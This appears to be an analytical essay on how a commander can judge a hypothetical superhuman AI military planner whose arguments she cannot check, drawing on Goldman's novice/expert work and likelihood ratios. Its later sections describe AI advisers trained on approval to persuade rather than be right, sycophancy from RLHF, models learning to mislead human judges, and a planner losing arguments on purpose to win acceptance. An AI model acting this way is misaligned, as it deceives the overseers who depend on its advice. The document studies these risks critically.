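# Winning the argument as evidence of expertise when a military AI adviser can out-argue any human

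## How a commander judges advisers whose reasoning is out of reach

In epistemology, the novice/expert problem is the question of how someone without expertise can justifiably decide which of several supposed experts to believe. Patients face it when two doctors disagree about an operation, and jurors face it when each side in a trial calls its own engineer. They lack the expertise to settle the matter by working through the technical reasoning themselves. Military commanders have mostly avoided facing the problem in full, because they have usually done the jobs of the officers who advise them. A planning AI far more capable than any human officer would change that. Such a system might also argue better than any human, and a commander who watched it win every argument with her staff would need to know how strongly those wins indicated expertise.

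The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether one man can examine another's claim to know something and find out if it is true, and whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In papers of 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, though he still thought that people could gain knowledge this way. But if the trust is blind, it is hard to see what grounds anyone could have for trusting one expert and not another.

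The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) looks for such grounds in *Experts*. He concedes to Hardwig that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion. But the novice may still have reasons, sometimes ordinary ones, for thinking that the expert has good reasons. Someone who cannot read a heart scan may know that this cardiologist has been right about such scans for twenty years.

Goldman concentrates on the case of two experts who contradict each other, partly because a hearer cannot settle their disagreement just by trusting what she is told. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to accept it. Even if that is so, she cannot accept two incompatible claims, so she has to choose between them using what she finds out about the speakers. Goldman compares her to a juror who did not see the crime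 but can learn whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. It is an open question whether similar checks exist for people whose claim to authority is intellectual.

### What makes an expert, and what an outsider can check

Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who has extensive knowledge of it, by which he means true beliefs, and the skills to apply that knowledge successfully to new questions. An expert must have more true beliefs, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. An expert must also meet an absolute threshold, because doing slightly better than an ignorant majority is not enough. Goldman admits that the position of this threshold is vague. Reputation is not part of the definition, since many people pass for experts without being any good.

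Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts* (a later chapter that shares its main title with Goldman's paper), defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a domain than most people and better skills for reasoning from it, and who is competent enough as a result. He argues against measuring expertise by true beliefs, using the example of Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend who instantly answers any question he asks. Max's mathematical beliefs are nearly all true, but he is not a mathematician. A staff officer who reads out a machine's plan is in Max's position, so his endorsement is not a second expert opinion, even if the briefing is accurate.

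Grundmann also denies that experts must understand why they are right. His example is the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who solved hard problems correctly without having proofs. If Grundmann is right, a planning system could be an expert even if it explains itself badly. A commander should worry more about the possibility that it explains itself well but is not an expert.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only someone with the relevant expertise can check it, and exoteric if an outsider may be able to. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary a novice does not know, but a commander could understand every word of "The enemy's reserve will take nine hours to reach the river" and still be unable to tell whether it is true. Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of most expert arguments, and he adds that a novice will also struggle to judge how strongly the premises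 support the conclusion.

A claim that only experts can assess at one time can become one that anyone can check later. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only have guessed whether it was true, but anyone outside in Santa Fe on the day will know. Novices can use such claims to identify experts, because a person who keeps getting them right in advance must have some source of knowledge that the rest of us lack.

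Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two rivals, and he does not pretend that the list is complete:

- The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's. The novice cannot check most of the premises, but she can observe how each expert copes with the other's objections.
- Agreement from other experts. Numbers count for something, provided that the people who agree have not simply copied one another.
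- Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them. Degrees, accreditation and professional posts are appraisals of this kind in a standing form.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding.
- Track record, meaning how often the expert's past answers turned out to be right. Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best source, though she will often have no access to it.

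Agreement is trickier than it looks, and Goldman uses some probability theory to show why. The tool is the likelihood ratio: how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless. Write H for the claim, X(H) for "expert X believes H" and Y(H) for "expert Y believes H". X's opinion alone has the ratio

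P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)

and learning that Y agrees multiplies this by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, whether Y follows X always or only four times in ten. For example, suppose X endorses a plan with probability 0.8 if it is the better plan and 0.4 if it is not, for a ratio of 2. If Y then agrees nine times in ten regardless, the combined ratio is 0.72/0.36, which is still 2. If Y agrees nine times in ten when X is right but only six in ten when X is wrong, the ratio rises to 0.72/0.24, or 3. To count Y's agreement as further evidence, the novice needs some reason to think that Y would have caught at least a few of X's mistakes.

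Goldman and Grundmann rank the five sources differently. Grundmann thinks laypeople should first trust that science, when it works properly, admits only people who are at least minimally competent, and then follow the consensus among those people. He gives every other sign only marginal value. Neither ranking helps a commander much when her adviser is a superhuman planner. She can readily see the planner's arguments, but she has no community of independent superhuman planners to poll, and the planner's record in real campaigns is likely to be short.

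### How a staff plans and a commander chooses

The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the US military's planning doctrine, describes joint planning as working out how to use military capabilities "in time and space to achieve objectives" at an acceptable level of risk. No commander does this alone. Josh Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that one person cannot absorb the shifting intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply position while decisions keep arriving. A staff divides this work among sections. Each section tracks its own part of the situation and maintains what soldiers call a running estimate, which turns raw information into a judgement that the commander can use.

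The staff uses these estimates to build courses of action, which are plan options that set out what forces do, where and when. A commander normally wants more than one. Doctrine published by the Sri Lanka Navy describes steps that many armed forces share. The staff first wargames each option, playing it through to find its strengths, weaknesses, risks and shortfalls, and the points where it might need further planning. The staff then compares the remaining options with one another and against fixed criteria. The commander decides, and the staff turns the decision into a plan or an order. The same doctrine describes wargaming as the most reliable basis for understanding a course of action "short of execution". That is a large qualification, because a wargame is only as reliable as its assumptions about how the enemy will behave.

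The commander chooses after an argument in which she ordinarily takes full part. She has planned crossings and withdrawals herself, so when the logistics officer says that a road will carry the traffic, she has her own view. She can judge him by how well his opinions match hers on the same subject. Philosophers call this direct calibration, a term that Goldman takes from Philip Kitcher. Scientists judge their colleagues this way, as generals do their staffs.

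Direct calibration stops working when the adviser is far better than the judge. Goldman allows that expertise comes in degrees, and his novice may know something about the subject but lack the confidence in her own opinions to let them settle a dispute between experts. A general with thirty years' service can therefore be an expert compared with almost everyone alive and a novice compared with the planner. When its plan matches the one she would have made, the advice changes little. She most needs to calibrate when the plan differs from hers, but then she can't reliably tell whether the difference is a blunder or the kind of insight that makes the planner worth having.

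The commander is not a novice about everything. She still has to judge how much risk is acceptable and for what objective, which planning skill cannot settle. She can also still follow her own staff's reasoning, so her situation is more lopsided than Goldman's standard case, in which the novice can follow neither expert. Understanding the staff is a tempting but bad reason to side with them, because a plan that is easy to follow can still lose the battle.

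### Planning tools in service, and a planner that is only supposed

AI has already entered staff work, though in a more limited role. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would use it first. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the Indo-Pacific command then planned to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

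Agent Network followed in June 2026. Its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department states that the system does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This assurance covers who decides, but not how a commander is supposed to judge options that are only seconds old.

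GenAI.mil is broader and more mundane. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to give its whole workforce access to commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT came later, with ChatGPT meant for document-heavy unclassified work that includes planning and logistics. C. Todd Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users could now get a first, second and third opinion. By Goldman's arithmetic, three models that agree are worth more than one only to the extent that each would avoid some of the others' errors, and models that learned from much of the same text may well share many errors.

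These tools draft, sort and summarise options for officers who can check much of the output. Richards and Arrington describe a 2025 Air Force trial at Nellis in which one vendor's AI system produced workable plans much faster than human planners, but only after the vendor had cleaned up the data. None of these systems plans a campaign better than a good staff can, let alone for reasons a general cannot follow.

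An AI adviser that can out-argue any human is hypothetical, but military writers have begun to take the idea seriously. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Oliver Hochfellner (2026) asks whether the traditional idea of operational art would survive an AI that could integrate knowledge, experience and creativity for itself. Operational art is the mix of method, experience and creativity that commanders use to turn strategic aims into action. It is easy to confuse the assumption that such an AI plans better than any human with the assumption that it argues better, and a commander receiving its advice observes only the arguing.

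### Two places to cross a river

In an invented case, a division has two days to cross a river. Its AI planner recommends a northern site, and its human staff recommends a southern one. The staff's engineer objects that the northern approach road will not carry bridging vehicles after rain, and the AI responds with drainage data and a different order of march. The intelligence officer objects that enemy guns can reach the northern bank. The AI replies that those guns are short of ammunition and explains how it inferred this from supply traffic. It then objects that an enemy armoured reserve could reach the southern site before the bridge is complete. The staff cannot answer this objection or the four that follow.

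The general can check part of what she has heard by sending an engineer to look at the northern road. But the claim of an ammunition shortage and the forecast about the armoured reserve both depend on a reading of thousands of fragmentary reports, so they will remain esoteric to her until the division is in the water.

She also does not know whether the developers trained the planner by rewarding plans that worked or plans that officers approved, and either could have produced the performance she has just watched. If they rewarded approval, the planner may be optimised for persuasion, meaning that it was trained or selected, on purpose or not, to have its advice accepted whether or not the advice is right.

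Views differ on how far that performance should move her towards the northern site. On Goldman's view it should move her somewhat, because an adviser who rebuts every objection while its own points stand is probably the one who knows more. A second view is that it should not move her at all, because an adviser able to win from either side would have won just as easily while recommending the wrong site. Others would try to repair the test by making the planner argue against an AI of equal ability, so that neither side can win on skill alone. A fourth view is that she should ignore the arguments and go by how often each adviser's past recommendations turned out well.

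Two questions of fact divide these views. The first is whether AI systems persuade people more successfully when they are right than when they are wrong. If they do, winning an argument is some evidence about the river, even when the winner is very good at arguing. Otherwise it is no evidence at all. The second is how officers respond to AI advice in practice, and whether hearing the AI's reasons helps them tell good advice from bad. A sound rule for weighing the planner's arguments doesn't help a general who would follow or ignore its advice regardless.

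## The view that the better arguer is probably the better expert

The general at the river has watched the planner answer her staff's objections while the staff failed to answer the planner's. On Goldman's view, this gives her some reason to prefer the northern site, even though she can check very little of what she heard. She has this reason only if she heard the exchange itself or a detailed account of it. Bare recommendations from each side, or an aide's two-line summary, would not give her this kind of evidence.

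### From performance to expertise, and from expertise to the river

Goldman distinguishes two ways in which an argument can justify a hearer in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. The general can get this when her engineer reports that the northern road is under water, since she can send someone to look and she knows what happens to heavy vehicles on flooded roads. In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer does not assess the premises. The general infers from the way the planner argued that it has more expertise than the staff, and therefore that its conclusion is probably correct.

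Novices seldom get direct justification on technical questions. Moldovan (2025), in *The limits of autonomous critical thinking*, notes that several earlier writers thought non-experts were unreliable at assessing technical arguments on their own. One of them, Grundmann, points out that laypeople often have no idea what to think about a specialised claim, and that finding one convincing is a poor guide to its truth. Many true scientific theories sound absurd at first hearing. He also thinks a layperson facing a real expert should defer, and so shouldn't weigh her own reasons at all. However, Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, tries to leave room for laypeople to scrutinise experts.

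The indirect route is meant for a novice who cannot judge the experts' arguments directly. In Goldman's example, a novice listens to two experts debate. The first offers what Goldman calls an "ostensible rebuttal" whenever the second presents evidence, but the second never manages to offer one in return. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are true, or how strongly the first expert's unanswered evidence supports his conclusion. But she can see whose points have been answered. Goldman calls the first expert's advantage dialectical superiority, and he thinks she may reasonably take it as a sign of greater expertise.

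This first inference is an inference to the best explanation. The planner had an answer each time and the staff had none, and a natural explanation is that the planner has more information about the subject, a better method of using it, or both. The second inference is that an adviser with greater expertise is more likely to endorse a true conclusion. The general reasons only about her advisers in the first step, much as a juror reasons about witnesses, and reaches a conclusion about the river in the second.

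The second step may be the weaker of the two. Goldman separates the primary questions in a field, which are the ones people want answered, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what leading people in the field make of it. For example, where the enemy's armoured reserve will be tomorrow is a primary question, while which reports bear on it and how other analysts have read them are secondary questions. He allows that someone who has mastered the secondary questions might count as an expert in a weak sense while being largely wrong about the primary ones. Arguing mostly displays knowledge of the secondary questions, so an adviser could know every report and answer every objection and still be wrong about where the reserve will be.

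Goldman does not treat the indicator as conclusive. He asks whether a novice may give more credence to one expert than to the other, which is less than accepting that expert's view outright, so a general whose confidence in the view rose from 50% to 60% would be following his advice. He also distinguishes the indicator from debating skill. Quick and smooth replies might suggest that a speaker already knows the other side's points and has thought them through, but he regards these signs as much more tenuous, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it. He calls the proper use of indirect justification "a very delicate matter".

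He explains dialectical superiority by example, without defining it in a way that separates it from debating skill. The rough idea seems clear enough. It should depend on whether each side has replied to the other's evidence, and not on timing or the choice of which points to fight over, though either can win over an audience.

### Why a false position might be harder to defend

Goldman's argument depends entirely on expertise. If being right helps a person argue, his conclusion gets extra support, but he does not claim that it does.

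It plausibly does help. Suppose that the enemy's reserve really can reach the southern site before the bridge is complete. An officer who defends that site has to deny the reports of the reserve or explain why it would arrive late, and every explanation is a new claim about fuel or roads or orders that may clash with something else his audience knows. The officer on the other side has an easier time, because separate reports about a real column of tanks tend to fit together. (An enemy who is good at deception can reverse this, by making the false picture the tidy one.)

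The psychologist Hugo Mercier holds that reasoning exists largely for use between people. Speakers use it to find arguments that will convince others, and hearers use it to check what speakers tell them. Speakers heavily favour their own side, but hearers who are hard to satisfy restrain them. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, summarise his later account of the checks that hearers apply. People compare a message with what they already believe and judge the arguments for it. They also consider whether the source had access to the facts, how often it has been right, how many others agree, and whether it has an incentive to take care.

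Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo compare these checks with Goldman's five sources of evidence and find close parallels, which suggests that ordinary people already do something like what he recommends. The parallel is loosest for argument, the source that matters here. They match Goldman's criterion of argument with the checks on a message's content, but in those checks hearers use their own knowledge to judge whether the argument is good, which looks more like direct justification than indirect.

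The experiments have the same problem. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave people arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, and many switched to the correct answer. Even very young children find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. These results are good evidence that argument leads people towards the truth when they can follow it, but the general cannot follow the inference from supply traffic to the state of the enemy's ammunition. Her engineer and her intelligence officer can follow more of the planner's case, though, and if weak arguments tend to fail with people who understand them, she can learn something from whether the case persuades those two.

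Mercier is less optimistic about experts who argue in front of lay people. He expects experts to be as biased towards their own opinions as anyone else. In a field where few arguments are strong enough to settle a question, their knowledge gives them more material to defend what they already think. Discussion with other experts corrects this bias if they really disagree, but experts who already agree may become more extreme. Lay people who cannot evaluate the arguments rely on how much they trust the speaker and whether the message fits their beliefs. Mercier thinks these methods can fail if the listeners have no sustained dealings with the expert, or if they already hold strong opinions when they watch the debate.

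A general and her staff usually meet the first condition, since they have worked together for months and she has seen the intelligence officer make mistakes, but she may have had the planner for only three weeks. The second condition is harder, because generals tend to form a view of a river crossing soon after they see the map. If she has favoured the southern site from the start, the planner's replies will sound weaker to her than they are. Exhaustion would probably make this worse, since in Mercier's view people too tired to evaluate a message properly become more stubborn rather than more gullible.

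Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo say that there is no systematic empirical account of how real novices choose between experts. They criticise Goldman for assuming that the novice is competent and unbiased. They point to the large groups of people who follow anti-science gurus, in patterns too regular to dismiss as occasional mistakes.

### How far a win should move her

Goldman used likelihood ratios to analyse agreement among experts, but he did not apply them to arguments. The extension is simple. Take the claim that an adviser has the better plan, and express the general's confidence in it as odds, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. After she sees the adviser win the exchange,

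new odds = prior odds × P(wins | has the better plan) / P(wins | has the worse plan)

Suppose that two human planners disagree, exactly one of them has the better plan, and that planner wins the argument 75% of the time. The other wins 25% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. If the general initially gave the winner's plan a 50% chance of being better, her odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If she initially gave it 20% because it looked reckless, her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. She has learned something from the exchange but should still think the loser's plan is more likely to be better.

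The 75% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the figure for military planners. With a 60% win rate, the ratio would be 1.5, and the sceptical general's estimate would rise from 20% to about 27%. Draws need not change the ratio. If 40% of exchanges end without a clear winner, the planner with the better plan wins 45%, and the other planner wins 15%, the ratio for a clear win is still 3.

It helps to ask what would have to be true of Goldman's two inferences for the ratio to be as high as 3. Let w be the probability that the better expert wins the exchange, and t the probability that the better expert has the better plan. If the general has no idea beforehand which planner is the better expert, and if winning depends only on expertise, then the winner has the better plan with probability

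wt + (1 − w)(1 − t)

The first term covers cases where the better expert wins and is right, and the second covers cases where the weaker expert wins and happens to be right. If w and t are both 0.8, the total is 0.68 and the ratio is only about 2. Both would have to be about 0.85 for the total to reach 0.75. If either is 0.5, the total is 0.5 regardless of the other, so even a strong link between arguing and expertise is no evidence about who is right unless expertise is also linked to the answer to this particular question. If truth also makes a position easier to defend, as in the previous argument, the ratio will be somewhat higher than this formula gives.

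The general can multiply the ratios from several wins only if each win is separate evidence. The planner beat the engineer and then the intelligence officer. If it also beats the logistics officer, three separate wins at a ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the general's confidence from 50% to about 96%. But the officers all work from much the same picture of the enemy. If that picture lacks the one fact that would rule out the northern plan, none of them can raise it, and the third win adds little to the first. Goldman's warning about experts who echo one another applies to opponents as well.

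### A planner with more answers than anyone

The view extends naturally to an AI adviser. Suppose that the planner is far better than any officer. It has read all the supply reports and compared many more versions of the crossing than the staff had time to consider, so it has probably considered their objections already. It will win nearly every argument because it knows more. A person who distrusted it for always having an answer would be distrusting it for something we should expect from a better planner.

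Probability also supports this view. If the AI planner kept losing arguments about drainage to a major of engineers, the general would rightly begin to doubt that it was a superior planner. But if a loss would lower her confidence in it, a win has to raise that confidence at least a little, because her present confidence should be the average of what it would be after a win and after a loss, weighted by how likely each is.

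The rise may be very small. Suppose that a planner superior to her staff would win 99% of her arguments with them, and an inferior one would win 90%. If the probability that she is superior starts at 50%, a win raises it to about 52%, and a loss lowers it to about 9%. A loss by an adviser like this would therefore be much stronger evidence than a win. Someone who accepts the extension could reply that 90% is far too high, because an inferior planner could not keep finding answers for officers who know the ground. This seems right for human planners, who usually have to learn a subject before they can argue about it at length, but it is less obvious for a machine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that conversations with a chatbot can have large and lasting effects on people's attitudes, but such effects don't show that the chatbot was right.

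The extension also holds only if the planner recommends what its expertise supports. Goldman treats an expert's interests as a separate source of evidence, so a general who follows him would also have to look into how the developers trained the planner, even if it won every argument.

### Telling a real rebuttal from an ostensible one

Goldman's novice can identify only ostensible rebuttals. She can tell that the first expert has replied to a point, but not whether the reply is true or whether it would defeat the point if it were, so a false reply counts for as much with her as a true one.

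Grundmann builds his main objection on this. A novice can measure dialectical competence by what she can observe, such as how many objections a speaker raises and answers and how fast, but a quack may do as well on that measure as a genuine expert, or better. Dialectical competence becomes a reliable sign of expertise if she measures it by whether the objections are good and the answers correct, but she would need to be an expert to judge that. He concludes that dialectical competence has no substantial weight as evidence of expertise.

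A novice can notice some things that this serious objection overlooks. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024), in *Expanding epistemic public trust*, defend the way experts argue as a fallible sign of their competence. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea of dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution argues with a palaeontologist about transitional fossils and just repeats his claim. A listener who knows no palaeontology can still tell that he has not answered the palaeontologist.

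Avitabile and Demichelis take their main case from an Italian talk show in April 2021, and it shows how little listeners can learn from a debate about who is the better expert. The politician Claudio Borghi cited the epidemiologist John Ioannidis as saying that lockdowns had brought little or no benefit. The scientist Andrea Crisanti replied only that the emptiness of the remark spoke for itself. A viewer keeping score would have had to give Borghi the point. A week later Ioannidis appeared on the same programme and corrected what Borghi had attributed to him. In another exchange Borghi objected that Crisanti was an expert on mosquitoes, not human viruses, and Crisanti answered that epidemics have ecological features that do not depend on what is spreading. Avitabile and Demichelis think that only this second reply gave viewers a reason to trust him, but most viewers could not tell whether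 it was true.

Sometimes a novice can catch a bad rebuttal herself because she can check part of it without expertise. In *how to learn what is true*, the economist David Friedman describes reading an attack on a book by the historian John Boswell just after finishing the book himself. The attack badly misrepresented the book, which persuaded Friedman that Boswell had a reasonable case, because "People who have good arguments do not need bad ones." He admits that other critics might have had better arguments. The general could similarly compare the planner's account of her engineer's objection with what the engineer actually said, or look for contradictions among the planner's replies. These checks would catch a careless planner but would do little against one that quotes accurately and stays consistent.

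The best answer to Grundmann is that the novice does not have to recognise a false rebuttal if the other expert can. When the first expert gives a reason, anyone who knows better can contradict him. If his rival is competent and has every motive to expose a false rebuttal, one that survives is more likely to be real. Suppose the rival exposes half of all false rebuttals and never discredits a real one. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, in favour of the rebuttal being real. If the rival exposes only one false rebuttal in twenty, the ratio falls to 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

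Goldman's view therefore depends on the loser's competence as well as the winner's. When the planner said that the enemy's guns were short of ammunition, the intelligence officer had no reply. His silence supports the claim if he had studied the same supply traffic and would have spotted a misreading. But the planner drew its conclusion from thousands of fragmentary reports, and if the officer had time to read only a few of them, he would probably have had no reply even if the planner was wrong.

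## The view that winning proves nothing once the adviser can win either side

On the second view, the general's staff would probably have lost the argument whichever site the planner recommended, so she should discount the whole exchange, including the intelligence officer's silence.

The planner could win either side because it argues so well that the general's staff cannot exploit its mistakes, or because it is optimised for persuasion. In the first case, it may still recommend the plan it rates most likely to work, so the general can learn something from the recommendation even if the debate is worthless as evidence. In the second, training the planner to get its plans accepted can change which plan it recommends.

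### An adviser that wins from either side

Suppose the planner wins 96% of its exchanges with the staff when it has the better plan and 94% when it has the worse one. The likelihood ratio for a win is 0.96/0.94, or about 1.02. A general who initially gave the planner a 50% chance of having the better plan would raise that to about 50.5% after seeing it win.

Winning more often when it is right would hardly help. No adviser can win more than 100% of the time, so the ratio for a win can never exceed

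1 / P(wins | has the worse plan)

If an adviser wins 94% of its arguments when it is wrong, a win can be at most about 1.06 times as likely when it is right. An adviser that wins 60% of the time when right and 30% when wrong loses far more arguments, but it is twice as likely to win when it is right. Skill in argument therefore makes a win less informative once it lets the adviser win the argument for most of its bad plans.

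In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex post, the blogger Scott Alexander describes being unable to tell true arguments from false ones when he read about ancient history. He found Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric books so convincing that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read the rebuttals, they seemed decisive, and so did the replies to them. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. Since some of those arguments had to be wrong, he decided that his sense of being convinced was worthless in that field, and he deferred to professors of archaeology. He concludes that if a false argument sounds as convincing as a true one, its convincingness is no evidence and he should keep the opinion he started with.

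The general could try something similar by asking the planner to defend the southern site the next day before different officers. If it wins again, the first win was little evidence for its original recommendation. She would learn less from a loss than it seems, because an adviser trained to get its recommendations accepted might lose on purpose.

AI systems can already out-persuade people from either side on some tasks. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI persuaders with people paid to persuade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the people at steering others towards both correct and wrong answers, while DeepSeek v3 was better only at steering them towards wrong ones. Beating human persuaders from both sides is still some way short of the point where winning proves nothing, which requires nearly equal success with truth and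 falsehood.

Some evidence also suggests that arguing for falsehoods leaves detectable traces. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders used misleading statements without any outright false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A competent opponent can in principle catch a false statement, which fits the earlier argument that truth is easier to defend. But this advantage affects who wins only if the staff find the report that contradicts the false statement before the general decides.

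The ceiling applies only to what the general cannot check. Her engineer's findings on the northern road are still evidence, though weaker evidence if the planner chose where he looked.

### What the recommendation is worth by itself

She still has reason to take the planner's advice into account. Suppose she knows from other evidence that it picks the better of two plans 80% of the time, and she has no opinion of her own about the river. She should be about 80% confident in the northern site, or odds of 4 to 1, as soon as the planner names it and before it gives any reasons. When it goes on to win the exchange, the odds rise only to about 4.09 to 1, or 80.3%. Ten wins would raise her confidence only to about 83%, even if each were separate evidence.

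Now suppose that the planner loses. The probability of a loss is 4% if it is right and 6% if it is wrong, so the ratio is two-thirds and her confidence falls to about 73%. This is a bigger change than a win produces, but the planner's site remains the favourite. The planner loses one argument in twenty-five even when its plan is good, so a single loss to a major of engineers is not enough reason for her to abandon this one.

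The recommendation can still raise her confidence a lot if she starts with doubts. If she gave the northern site only a 30% chance, and the planner is equally reliable whichever site is better, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Her confidence rises to about 63%, provided the planner has not already taken her reasons for doubt into account. Winning the argument then adds less than one percentage point.

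She could therefore have decided whom to believe from the planner's answer alone, without hearing the debate. The discussion is still worth holding for other reasons, since officers have to understand a plan to carry it out and may notice a practical problem along the way. But the debate cannot supply the 80% figure on which everything else now depends, and that figure is useful only if the planner recommends the site it rates highest.

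### An adviser trained to be accepted

Suppose plan A would succeed 70% of the time, but commanders accept it only 50% of the time, perhaps because it looks strange. Plan B would succeed 50% of the time, but commanders accept it 90% of the time because it resembles what they learned at staff college. An adviser whose developers rewarded it for acceptance will propose B, even though one rewarded for success would propose A. It can understand both plans and say nothing false about either, and still achieve a high acceptance rate by proposing the worse one.

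Rewarding the adviser only when the commander accepts its plan and the plan then works would still favour plan B, which is less likely to work. Plan A is accepted 50% of the time and works 70% of the time, so it earns the reward 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7). Plan B is accepted 90% of the time and works 50% of the time, so it earns the reward 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). B comes out ahead because this rule penalises a rejected plan as heavily as a failed one. Whether that is sensible depends on what happens after a rejection. If the staff's own plan would succeed half the time, proposing A gives the division a 60% chance of success overall, and proposing B gives it 50%. The developers would therefore have to reward the division's success whichever plan it used, and they could measure that only after the operation.

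Rewarding approval is much quicker. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people's judgements of a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls positive human feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour" and lists sycophancy (pandering to the user) among the results. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which bias in the original judgements distorts the reward and then the model's behaviour.

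*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters tend to mark down answers that admit uncertainty and to prefer polished, confident ones. A commander who rates briefings would probably do the same, with more reason, because she needs a decision by nightfall. She will also rarely check the sources. The planner's claim about ammunition looked well sourced to everyone in the room, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that developers skip this expensive step when they collect preferences.

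Even without asking commanders for ratings, a supplier can select for plans they accept. It might field two versions of a planner, count how often headquarters adopt each one's plans, keep the more popular version, and repeat this for several rounds. Everyone involved may sincerely regard adoption as a measure of quality, and it often will be, because commanders reject many bad plans. But adoption becomes a poor measure when the supplier optimizes for it hard enough to find the bad plans that commanders like.

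In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It now thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI relied on the trial. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. Flattery is easy to recognise, but an AI planner could recommend slightly worse river crossings for years, because each failure would look like bad luck.

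### Where people pay for a convincing manner

Courts had a version of this problem long before language models. Goldman reports that Scott Brewer's 1998 warning about demeanour that is paid for applies to the sophists, the professional teachers of persuasive speech in ancient Greece, and to legal systems in which each side hires its own witnesses. A calm manner might be a fair sign of knowledge among people who have no reason to practise it, but once lawyers pay for calm witnesses, people who lack knowledge learn to be calm too.

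Recent legal scholarship is, if anything, harsher. In *Judging Demeanor*, Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr (2025) deny that a defendant's demeanour helps juries to assess guilt, and argue that it invites them to convict people who look like criminals. Griffin (2024) questions the popular belief that skilful cross-examination brings out the truth, and notes how confidence in demeanour has endured. Both works concern the courtroom, but demeanour may be an even worse guide to an AI planner, because a human witness may still give himself away by sweating, while the planner's composure results from how its developers built and trained it.

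Training on approval can shape an adviser's rebuttals as well as its manner, so Goldman's advice to judge by the rebuttals does not solve this problem. If developers reward the planner for satisfying people in the general's position, it gets no more reward for a true reply than for a false one that she can't tell apart from it.

### What training on approval has done to advice

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that fairly ordinary training can make language models more convincing without making them much more accurate. They used two models that were small even then, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They trained both on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then paid 45 people to judge the output, with three minutes for each answer, ten for each program and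 bonuses for judging correctly. Across three set-ups, approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the set-up where approval rose by 9.4.

The judges also became much worse at catching errors. In one question-answering set-up, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. In the other, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Even if the judges had accepted every correct answer in the first set-up, they would have been at most 2.4 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one before training, and 1.5 times as likely afterwards.

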